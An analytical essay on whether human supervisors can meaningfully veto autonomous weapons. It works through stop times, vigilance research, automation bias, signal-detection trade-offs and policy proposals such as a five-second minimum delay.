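Suppose a weapon starts a new engagement every 2 seconds, the first is a mistake, and the supervisor begins to respond the moment it starts. If the stop time is 6 seconds, the weapon commits itself to three more engagements, at 2, 4 and 6 seconds, before it halts. (This counts the one that coincides with the halt.) In general:

further engagements before the halt = stop time ÷ interval between engagements, rounded down

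Suppose a weapon has 20 targets on its list and starts an engagement every 2 seconds, and its supervisor takes 6 seconds from the first engagement to stop it. The weapon engages four targets, and the stop prevents the other 16 engagements. At one engagement every half-second, the weapon would engage 13 targets and the stop would prevent seven engagements. At one every 10 seconds, it would engage only the first target. Slowing the weapon to one engagement every 4 seconds would help as much as halving the supervisor's stop time to 3 seconds, since either change would reduce the engagements after the first from three to one.

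So the veto is useless for the first engagement but may be very useful for the series. *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons as one of degree, since people react so much more slowly than machines. In a single engagement that is too fast to stop, there is no difference, because both weapons do exactly the same thing, but over the series of 20 the difference is 16 targets.

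Armed forces have long relied on humans on the loop. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS (2015), describe supervised defences whose crews can reach the machine and physically disable it if it malfunctions and does not respond to the software command to stop. This is a real safeguard, but it is slow. If a crew took 30 seconds to reach the power switch, a weapon firing at a new target every 2 seconds would start 15 more engagements in that time.

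The calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises the first mistake as one, which may not happen. If the pattern becomes clear only when a third engagement starts, the halt comes 4 seconds later and the weapon engages six targets instead of four. The calculation also assumes that the series of engagements lasts longer than the time needed to stop it. If ten drones dive on ten targets in the same second, the stop command comes too late to prevent any of the attacks.

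The value of stopping the weapon also depends on why it made a mistake. A faulty sensor or a badly chosen setting will probably cause the same mistake again, so halting the weapon spares its next victims. But if mistakes are unrelated and occur in only one of every hundred engagements, the 16 engagements that the supervisor prevents would have contained 0.16 mistakes on average. The stop would mostly have protected legitimate targets, and in air defence it would have left the ship or base exposed.

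A veto that halts a series of engagements gives the supervisor some control over the attack as a whole, but it doesn't help the people in the first aircraft or vehicle, because it was already too late to stop that engagement.

### Earlier warning

One objection to the argument is that warning the supervisor sooner would lengthen the window. Experiments with drivers suggest that this works. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2021 paper, each extra second of warning makes people only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds slower to take over, so they keep most of the added second. A radar on an aircraft can give a ship earlier warning of a sea-skimming missile because it can detect the missile beyond the ship's horizon.

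Earlier warnings have limits. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may take a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. A ship's system that warned of every possible threat 27 kilometres away would warn of many that it would never engage. No warning of a grenade can come before somebody fires it, unless the crew already knows where the attacker is.

Better alarms and more practice help supervisors respond faster, but they don't give them more time to stop the weapon. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, people took over about a second faster the second time. They also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, though few experiments tested this. But something has to trigger the alarm, and if the weapon can detect its own mistake, it can break off by itself sooner than any supervisor could stop it. An alarm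 is most useful when the weapon can detect an anomaly but can't determine what it means, such as a track with the speed of a missile on the route of a scheduled flight.

### Aborting in flight

Another approach is to let the stop command take effect even after launch. The American "hold fire" order for Patriot does this, since it also applies to missiles already in flight. If an interceptor takes 30 seconds to reach its target and can destroy itself until the last 2, the supervisor has 28 seconds after launch to stop it. This approach does not help with guns, because their rounds cover 1.5 kilometres in about a second and a half and nobody can recall them.

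The ability to abort after launch helps most with weapons that fly far or slowly, such as loitering munitions with a remote link. It doesn't help if the enemy jams the link or the munition has no antenna. An abort can also be the wrong decision. If a ship aborts its interceptor and the target was a missile after all, the ship has lost that interceptor and has less time to fire another.

### Holding fire by default

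A designer can also replace the veto with an approval rule, under which the weapon attacks only if a human approves in time. This removes the danger of a late stop command, but it puts the human in the loop rather than on it, so it is not a defence of supervision.

The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, points out that approval in air defence takes time even when the operator merely accepts the machine's recommendation. If a missile travelling at 850 metres per second is 1.5 kilometres away, an average urgent response would come almost half a second after impact.

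Waiting for human approval is much less of a problem when the target is a parked lorry, which will usually still be there afterwards. A mixed rule could let the weapon fire automatically at tracks that clearly match a missile and require approval for the rest. Most of the judgement would then be made beforehand, when someone defines a clear match, so the rule is a form of prior limit.

### The five-second minimum

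In 2026 Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed a legal minimum window of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. She makes the case in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, and a longer ARI report, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), asks Congress to write the minimum into law. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified. The rule would not cover the fastest defensive systems. Viteznik's examples are C-RAM and vehicle defences such as Trophy and Iron Fist, for which she writes that the window is a matter of "physics, not doctrine".

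The proposal addresses cases where the time to object is short by choice. It would not help a crew facing a grenade, but it would stop a designer from giving a supervisor only two seconds to object to an attack on a lorry. Anyone who wanted the weapon to act faster would have to justify it.

The evidence for five seconds is weaker than the proposal suggests. ARI holds that people cannot build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds, and that the gains level off after about seven. It relies on the motorway experiment by Lu and colleagues, who did not test five seconds. They found that people's memory of which lane each car was in improved between one and three seconds but not after that, while other kinds of understanding kept improving up to 7, 12 or 20 seconds. They concluded that no single warning time suits every situation. Their scenes were simple, and their participants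 were watching closely and had no decision to make, so a supervisor might well need longer.

The idea that five seconds is much more useful than two has better support. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got safely past a hazard, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Five seconds is also more than twice the average urgent takeover time.

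ARI sets an upper bound on the length of a pause using research on combat identification, which found that people identified targets less well when position updates were about ten seconds late. But a supervisor who waits ten seconds while the display keeps updating would still have current information, so this research provides little evidence about how long a pause should be.

ARI's own example also suggests that a five-second minimum is too short. ARI says the operator in one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns had less than ten seconds, and concludes that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless in windows of ten seconds or less. Viteznik partly accepts this, writing that the minimum would not fix the problem but could make a fix possible. ARI adds that operators also need training, suitable displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

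The effect of the five-second delay also depends on what happens when it ends. If the weapon then fires unless someone has objected, the human is still on the loop, with more time to object. If it waits for approval, the human is in the loop and the delay only prevents hasty approval. ARI calls the measure a "Human in the Loop" delay and wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which suggests that the weapon should wait for approval. A law would have to require approval explicitly, because a delay alone is compatible with either arrangement.

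A minimum countdown for each engagement does not limit how many engagements run at once. A weapon could comply with the rule by starting ten five-second countdowns together, leaving the supervisor half a second for each target. Limiting the number of simultaneous engagements per supervisor would prevent this, as would requiring the countdowns to run one after another.

The exemption for the fastest defences makes sense for Trophy, which shoots at projectiles rather than people and would be useless with a five-second delay. But it means the law would not apply where the argument from speed is strongest. The exemption also depends on how the system classifies its target. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot classified a British jet as an incoming missile. If the exemption covered every defence against missiles, that mistake would have removed the crew's five-second delay.

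## The argument from monitoring: supervisors miss errors even when they have time

A supervisor with plenty of time to stop a wrong engagement may still let it go ahead because they do not notice that it is wrong. The argument from monitoring holds that this will happen often. In steps, it runs:

1. A veto prevents a wrong engagement only if the supervisor recognises the mistake and acts on it.
2. Supervising a reliable weapon means watching a machine that is nearly always right and looking out for its rare mistakes.
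3. People who do this kind of work miss a substantial share of the mistakes, even with the evidence in front of them.
4. The veto therefore fails to prevent a substantial share of wrong engagements.

None of these statements mentions speed. The argument would be the same if every engagement took an hour, far longer than any stop time. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an essay on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, likewise lists the limits of human thinking and the shortage of time as separate obstacles to control.

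The conclusion is weaker than that of the argument from speed. A stop command that arrives too late prevents nothing, whereas an inattentive supervisor still catches some mistakes. The force of the argument depends on how many they catch, how many correct engagements they stop along the way, and whether training or equipment can improve those figures. (The second premise fails for a weapon that makes frequent mistakes, but nobody should field such a weapon.)

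### How attention declines on watch

In the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers missed more submarines the longer they had been watching, though they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a report by the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran a series of experiments in response.

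Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes. Detections fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

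A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message an hour into the watch, urging participants to try harder, also sharply improved it. But when Mackworth warned participants to expect more skips once an imaginary aircraft entered a danger zone, the warning made no difference.

The skip lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. A track on a radar console stays on the screen, and people do better when signals are easy to see. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on about 600 trainees for a US Army air defence research unit. People detected 94.9 per cent of signals when a needle swung to one side of a meter, but 82.2 per cent when one lamp in a flashing ring failed to light. Clearer signals help, but a designer can make a mistake stand out only if the system has detected it, and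 a system that has misclassified an airliner as a missile displays a missile on the console.

### Why people miss rare mistakes

People can still miss rare targets when they have more time to look. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search imitation baggage X-rays for a target and varied how many images contained one. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that this kind of search differs from Mackworth's test because baggage screeners and radiologists look at an image that stays in front of them until they choose to move on.

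People who rarely find a target need more evidence before they report one, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. People also miss rare targets in moving displays, which are closer to a radar screen than a still X-ray is. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes these misses to the demand for more evidence rather than to ending the search sooner. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

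Wolfe's team tried seven remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did making people respond more slowly. That last result is a problem for ARI's proposed five-second minimum, because it suggests that people given more time do not necessarily look harder. If a weapon makes five wrong engagements in every 1,000, its supervisor is looking for errors half as common as the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment.

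### Why reliable automation makes monitoring harder

Screeners and radiologists search for targets themselves, while a weapon supervisor checks a machine that has already searched. People tend to check a machine less than they should if it usually works, which psychologists call complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

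When people had nothing to do except watch the engine readings, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This suggests that a weapons supervisor with no other duties could avoid much of the complacency. It is less reassuring for a supervisor who also has to follow other tracks and answer the radio. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

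A more reliable weapon can be safer even if its supervisor grows complacent and misses a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose a weapon makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 engagements and an alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of them, so ten get through. If engineers cut the mistakes to five and the supervisor, now complacent, catches only 40 per cent, three get through. But the supervisor has prevented two wrong engagements rather than 40, so safety now depends almost entirely on the weapon's reliability.

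People who only watch also lose track of what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had left more of the work to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from active to passive processing. People watching a machine decide don't have to build up the picture of the situation that they would need to make the decision themselves.

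In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that such problems come from how work is divided between people and machines. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. One of these parts is watching for the machine's failures, which Mackworth had shown people do badly. Operators also lose their skill because they seldom do the task any more. And if designers give the machine a decision because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way to check it.

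That last point is weaker for the kind of mistake Amoroso and Tamburrini describe, such as a classifier taking a school bus for an ostrich. A person can recognise this mistake at a glance without being better than the machine overall, but only if they can see the picture. A supervisor who sees only a symbol on a radar display has little information beyond the data that misled the weapon.

### Automation bias in military tasks

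Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. A supervisor who lets a weapon fire at an airliner makes both errors at once, because the console shows the aircraft as a target and gives no warning of a mistake.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a randomly right or wrong recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. After hearing from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and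 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they do not show how often the AI misled people.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, which people could check for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These rates include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. Where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

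This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on trained supervisors. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it, and the academy's selection of cadets could also contribute. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both could be right if training reduces the bias without removing it.

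The test was also easier than supervising a weapon. Cadets made their own judgement before they saw the AI's, whereas a supervisor usually sees the weapon's classification first. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment could not measure failures to act when nothing prompts a person to do so.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But their count seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI. The AI gave correct advice in about half the trials, so 45 per cent of all trials is about nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. Since cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, most cadets had probably agreed with the AI from the start. The figure is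 therefore poor evidence that supervisors would distrust a weapon that was right.

### The price of catching more mistakes

A supervisor can fail by letting a wrong engagement go ahead or by stopping a right one. Signal detection theory explains both failures by two properties of the person. Sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong engagements from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they act. The usual measure of sensitivity is

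d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong engagements the supervisor stops, F is the share of right engagements they stop, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who stops right and wrong engagements equally often has a d′ of zero.

Suppose a weapon carries out 1,000 engagements, of which five are wrong and the rest are valid. The supervisor stops 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the valid ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. The supervisor therefore prevents three errors, misses two and blocks about 30 valid engagements. About ten in every eleven vetoes are mistaken because valid engagements are 199 times as common as wrong ones.

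The same person could catch more errors by acting on less evidence. The table keeps d′ constant and changes only the criterion.

| Wrong engagements stopped | Right engagements stopped | Errors prevented, of 5 | Errors missed | Valid defences blocked, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 60% | 3% | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 1 | 98 |
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 196 |

A single missile hit can disable a ship, so blocking even one defence can do serious harm. If 20 missiles come in and the supervisor has a 3 per cent chance of blocking the defence against each, the chance of blocking at least one is 46 per cent, though another weapon may still stop that missile. If the supervisor prevents three errors for every 30 defences blocked, supervision does more good than harm only if a wrong engagement is more than ten times as bad as a blocked defence. That could be true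 if the wrong target is an airliner and the ship has other defences, but it is much less likely if the blocked weapon was the last one that could have stopped the missile.

The supervisor of a loitering munition is in a better position, because stopping an attack on a parked lorry by mistake usually does little harm. The supervisor can therefore veto at the slightest doubt and catch 80 or 90 per cent of the errors.

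Psychologists disagree about whether sensitivity declines during a watch. See and colleagues (1995) analysed 42 studies and found that it fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions, according to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this decline could be an artefact. If people make hardly any false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion reduces their correct detections but cannot reduce their false alarms much further, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that studies using newer methods point most consistently to a stricter criterion and to lapses of attention.

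A commander can offset a stricter criterion by ordering supervisors to veto more readily, with the trade-off shown in the table. This order does not help with lapses, because a person who is not paying attention cannot act on the evidence, however strong it is.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Roboticists estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003. In its common form,

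fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. If a drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the person can attend to five others while it flies. The fan-out, the number of drones one person can handle, is therefore six.

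Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell objected that this leaves out waiting. A robot may have to wait while the operator deals with another, and the operator takes time to notice that a robot needs help and to work out what it was doing. They added these delays to the interaction time. With 15 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from six to three.

A more basic problem with applying the formula to autonomous weapons is that it estimates how many weapons one person can keep working, without measuring how many wrong engagements that person would notice. A weapon that can search and attack for hours without help has a very long neglect time, so the formula would allow one person to supervise hundreds of them.

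A supervisor who has time to check one engagement may not have time to check several that overlap. Suppose one person supervises four weapons, each weapon starts an engagement at random about once a minute, and each check takes 7 seconds. During any check, the chance that at least one of the other three weapons starts an engagement is about 30 per cent. With ten weapons, the chance is about 65 per cent, and checking every engagement would take about 70 seconds per minute, so the supervisor would have to leave some unchecked, however attentive they were.

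### Whether trained crews do better

Most of these experiments used volunteers who did dull tasks with little at stake. Klein and Feltmate themselves see "a degree of unreality" in many studies of watchkeeping. A crew defending a ship has trained for the job, works as a team and knows that a mistake could kill people.

Training and motivation do not prevent these errors. The research began with trained observers in wartime, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners also miss rare targets. The findings on declining attention apply mainly to long, quiet watches, when the weapon may react to a stray civilian aircraft, because a crew under attack is not bored. During an attack, complacency and automation bias are more likely problems, because the crew has many things to do at once and good reason to expect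 that any target is hostile.

### What helps, and by how much

Rest has the best evidence. In Bergum and Lehr's study, people who took ten minutes off after each half-hour of watching detected signals at an almost constant high rate over three watches, while people who worked for 90 minutes without a break got markedly worse. Rotating supervisors every half-hour should therefore prevent most of the decline in attention, but it would not change how rare the weapon's mistakes are or how much supervisors trust it.

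The evidence on adding a second person is mixed. Bergum and Lehr found that pairs who could talk about the signals kept detecting them at a high rate for 90 minutes. Pairs who sat together but could not discuss the signals did not do significantly better than people working alone. In Wolfe's searches for rare targets, working in pairs did not help. In theory, two supervisors who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent, if either could stop the weapon and their mistakes were unrelated. The pair would block about 59 valid defences in 1,000 engagements, fewer than a single supervisor who needed less evidence before stopping the weapon and so caught 80 per cent of errors. But two people looking at the same misleading display will tend to make the same mistakes.

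Pressure and rewards have uneven effects on detection. Trainees detected more signals throughout a watch of more than two hours when a lieutenant colonel or master sergeant occasionally looked in, but their performance still declined. Paying trainees 20 cents for each detection and deducting 20 cents for each miss helped for only the first 20 minutes. When the payments stopped, those trainees did worse than people who had never been paid. Telling people how they were doing made no significant difference in Bergum and Lehr's experiments, although Mackworth had found that it reduced or eliminated the decline. In searches for rare targets, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that offering unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, but rarity still affected people more than reward did.

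Another approach is to plant fake errors so that supervisors see errors more often. The bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe's experiment worked the same way, and both methods cause more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra images with known cancers did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. On a live weapon, planted errors would also be dangerous, because a supervisor might dismiss a real error as a test.

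Crews could instead take back some of the work. In a flight simulation like Parasuraman's, people who did the automated task by hand for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. An air defence crew could do something similar by switching the weapon to approval mode for part of each quiet watch. Practice can also help if the signal is always the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which detection became automatic after several hundred practice trials and no longer declined during a watch. A weapon's mistakes are unlikely to look alike often enough for crews to learn to detect them this way.

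A machine monitor could change the task more fundamentally. Suppose a second system compares every target with flight plans and transponder signals, and flags four of the five wrong engagements and 1 per cent of the right ones. The supervisor would then closely examine about 14 flagged engagements instead of 1,000, and mistakes would no longer be rare among them, because more than a quarter would be wrong. These numbers are hypothetical, and the benefit depends on the second system not failing for the same reasons as the first. The fifth wrong engagement would also be harder to catch than before, because a supervisor who relies on the flags has little reason to examine an engagement without one.

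## How speed and monitoring limits reinforce each other

A second system that flags suspect engagements helps a supervisor notice mistakes, but the flag is useless if it appears half a second before the gun fires. A ten-second delay gives the supervisor time to object, but it doesn't help if the supervisor hasn't noticed the mistake.

In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the International Committee of the Red Cross lists three things a human on the loop needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link. The table assumes that the link works and varies awareness and time. An engagement counts as fast if its decision window is shorter than an alert supervisor's stop time.

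| | Attentive supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow engagement** | Can notice a mistake and stop it | Has time to stop a mistake but may not notice it |
| **Fast engagement** | May notice a mistake but cannot stop it | May not notice a mistake, and could not stop it anyway |

An alert tank crew facing a grenade fired from 50 metres away lacks only the time to respond, while the supervisor of a loitering munition that shows its target a minute before the dive may have enough time but not be paying attention. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) note that military drone missions are often so monotonous that operators become tired, bored and easily distracted. Giving that supervisor two minutes instead of one would not make them more alert.

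### Multiplying the two chances

A veto prevents a wrong engagement only if the supervisor notices the mistake and then stops the weapon in time:

chance of an effective veto = chance of noticing the mistake × chance of stopping in time once noticed

As an invented example, suppose a supervisor notices 80 per cent of wrong engagements and stops 70 per cent of those in time. The veto then stops 56 per cent of all wrong engagements (0.8 × 0.7). If a shorter window lowers the two rates to 50 and 30 per cent, the veto stops only 15 per cent.

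If only one of the two problems is fixed, the other still limits how many mistakes the supervisor can stop. A supervisor who noticed every mistake would stop only 30 per cent of them. One who always stopped the weapon in time after noticing a mistake would stop 50 per cent, which is fewer than with the longer window and neither improvement.

The two problems compound in this way even if neither causes the other, because the chances multiply. They reinforce each other only if one makes the other worse. In the example, if the shorter window had reduced only the chance of stopping in time, the veto would have worked in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent of cases. It works in only 15 per cent because the supervisor also notices fewer mistakes when hurried. Experiments are needed to show whether real supervisors do the same.

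In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". Schwarz quotes this passage in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* and applies it to later weapons such as Phalanx.

Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, was early to describe both problems in air defence. He wrote that Patriot crews in 2003 had only a few seconds to decide. He also argued that these crews, and an Aegis crew in an earlier case, had only a veto, which they were "unwilling to use" against a computer they thought quicker and better than themselves. Unwillingness differs from inattention because a person can notice something odd and still defer to the machine. In the formula, unwillingness lowers the chance that a supervisor who has noticed the mistake will stop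 it in time.

### Time pressure makes people less accurate

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Those given ten seconds per bag were right 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for those given five. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. The miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher with five seconds, and the false alarm rate was 4 points higher.

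People in a hurry also demanded more evidence before they reported a weapon, and their sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96 on a scale comparable to d′. A weapon supervisor who stops 90 per cent of wrong engagements would also block about 6 per cent of valid ones at a d′ of 2.81, and about 25 per cent at 1.96.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Wolfe's team that slowing people's responses did not help them find rare targets. But people may need a certain amount of time to search properly and gain little from any more. Rieger and colleagues also put a weapon in half the bags, so their experiment did not test how haste and rarity combine.

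### Time pressure can make people rely more on the machine

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. In the main experiment, half of the 316 participants worked with a countdown on the screen and half without.

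Some participants saw the AI's recommendation before making their own choice. They followed 41 per cent of its wrong or inferior recommendations without a countdown and 59 per cent with one, but their overall score fell only from 77 to 74 per cent. The score of people working without the AI fell from 66 to 51 per cent under the countdown. The AI therefore hid most of the damage that haste did to people's own judgement, and a commander who looked only at overall results would hardly notice that the human check had weakened.

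The countdown may also have lasting effects. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the countdown on and off for the same participants. Reliance did not rise significantly when the countdown was on, apparently because people who had worked against the clock kept their hurried habits without it. If supervisors do the same, a crew that trains for missile attacks may accept the weapon's choice too quickly even when the crew has a minute to check it.

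In a simulated drone search for targets, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) also found that people relied more on an automated aid under time pressure. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a smaller difference in a pathology experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliance on AI advice was 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without it. Participants' confidence was about 3.6 out of 5 in both conditions, so they may not have realised they were deferring more.

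Two other experiments give less support to this link. The luggage screeners tested by Rieger and colleagues did not rely more on an automated aid when they had less time. But the aid was right only 85 per cent of the time, and people working without it were right 88 per cent of the time, so the screeners had little reason to trust it.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants gave an answer, saw the result from a facial recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer. They did so in 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds, compared with 14.8 per cent after ten seconds.

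However, people did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44 per cent after a two-second look and by 31 per cent after ten seconds. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

In another luggage experiment, Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that time pressure harmed performance when people saw the machine's advice before inspecting the luggage themselves, but not when they saw it afterward. Weapon supervisors usually see the machine's advice first.

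Swaroop's participants, working under a countdown, followed 44 per cent of bad recommendations when they had to choose before seeing them, compared with 59 per cent when they saw the recommendations first. But choosing first took them 55 seconds per puzzle rather than 41, and a fast engagement may not leave an operator enough time to do this.

### Why better overall results can mean a weaker veto

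Relying more on a machine can be sensible when time is short, because haste affects people more than machines. A navy might therefore welcome the effect that Rice and colleagues found with reliable aids. But a veto is useful only when the machine is wrong, which is when relying on it does harm.

In the earlier example, the weapon makes five wrong engagements in 1,000, and the supervisor stops three of them along with 30 valid ones. That supervisor makes the right choice 968 times. A supervisor who never objects makes the right choice 995 times, and so scores higher on accuracy despite preventing no wrong engagements. A navy that rewards supervisors for accuracy will therefore train them not to use the veto.

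### Inattention uses up the window

Lapses in monitoring also make speed a bigger problem, because a supervisor who notices a mistake late has less time left to stop it. Suppose the window is ten seconds and a supervisor needs four seconds to stop the weapon after noticing something wrong. An alert supervisor who notices after two seconds stops it at six seconds. A distracted one who notices after seven seconds is still within the window but can't stop the weapon until 11 seconds, which is one second too late.

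An engagement slow enough for an attentive supervisor can be too fast for a distracted one. In experiments on drivers, distraction barely delayed the first response, but drivers took several seconds to regain an understanding of the road. A distracted supervisor might likewise intervene almost as quickly as an alert one, but take much longer to know whether to intervene.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found a similar problem in an experiment where each operator managed four simulated strike drones. The drones often had to wait for the operator, mostly because the operator had lost track of the situation. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this sets a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

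They also tested a display that predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. It produced the worst performance of the four displays they compared. Operators used it to try to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once, and the extra work overwhelmed them. Tools meant to save a supervisor time can also take up attention.

### Speed encourages automation, which reduces practice

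Over years, speed can weaken monitoring by giving armed forces a reason to automate. Singer describes how commanders promise to keep a human in the loop and then make exceptions, such as for attacks too fast for a person to answer or for robots that have lost contact with their operators. Some manufacturers had built robots that could find a sniper and mark the position with a laser, and an American officer pointed out that these robots could also shoot the sniper.

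Trying to save staff also forces robots to make more decisions by themselves, because each person has more robots to watch. Singer reports that the US Army planned to have two people supervise ten ground robots, although operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled two drones instead of one.

People then get less practice at making those decisions. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in industrial operators, and Schwarz expects soldiers to lose practice in moral judgement as well. She also points out that frequent software updates can prevent operators from learning how a weapon behaves. An operator whose knowledge is out of date will find it harder to recognise a mistake quickly.

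The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the effects of time pressure. Singer and Schwarz give examples and arguments but do not measure how supervisors' skills change over the years.

### When hesitation counts as consent

Under a veto rule, a shorter window leads to more attacks on tracks the supervisor still doubts. Suppose a supervisor has doubts about ten tracks and would need one second to settle the first doubt, two seconds for the second, and so on up to ten. An eight-second window for each track leaves two doubts unsettled, and a three-second window leaves seven. If the supervisor stops the weapon only when sure of a mistake, the weapon fires at all seven of those tracks, whereas under an approval rule it would fire at none.

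A supervisor could instead veto whenever in doubt, which would make the veto work almost like an approval rule. In missile defence, this would leave the ship unprotected against seven possible missiles.

The default also makes it hard to tell afterwards what the person was thinking. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, failing to answer in time counted as saying the bag was safe. One participant with the five-second limit never pressed the key for a safe bag and let the time run out instead. A weapon's log would be ambiguous in the same way, because a supervisor who checked the target and agreed would leave the same record as one who looked away.

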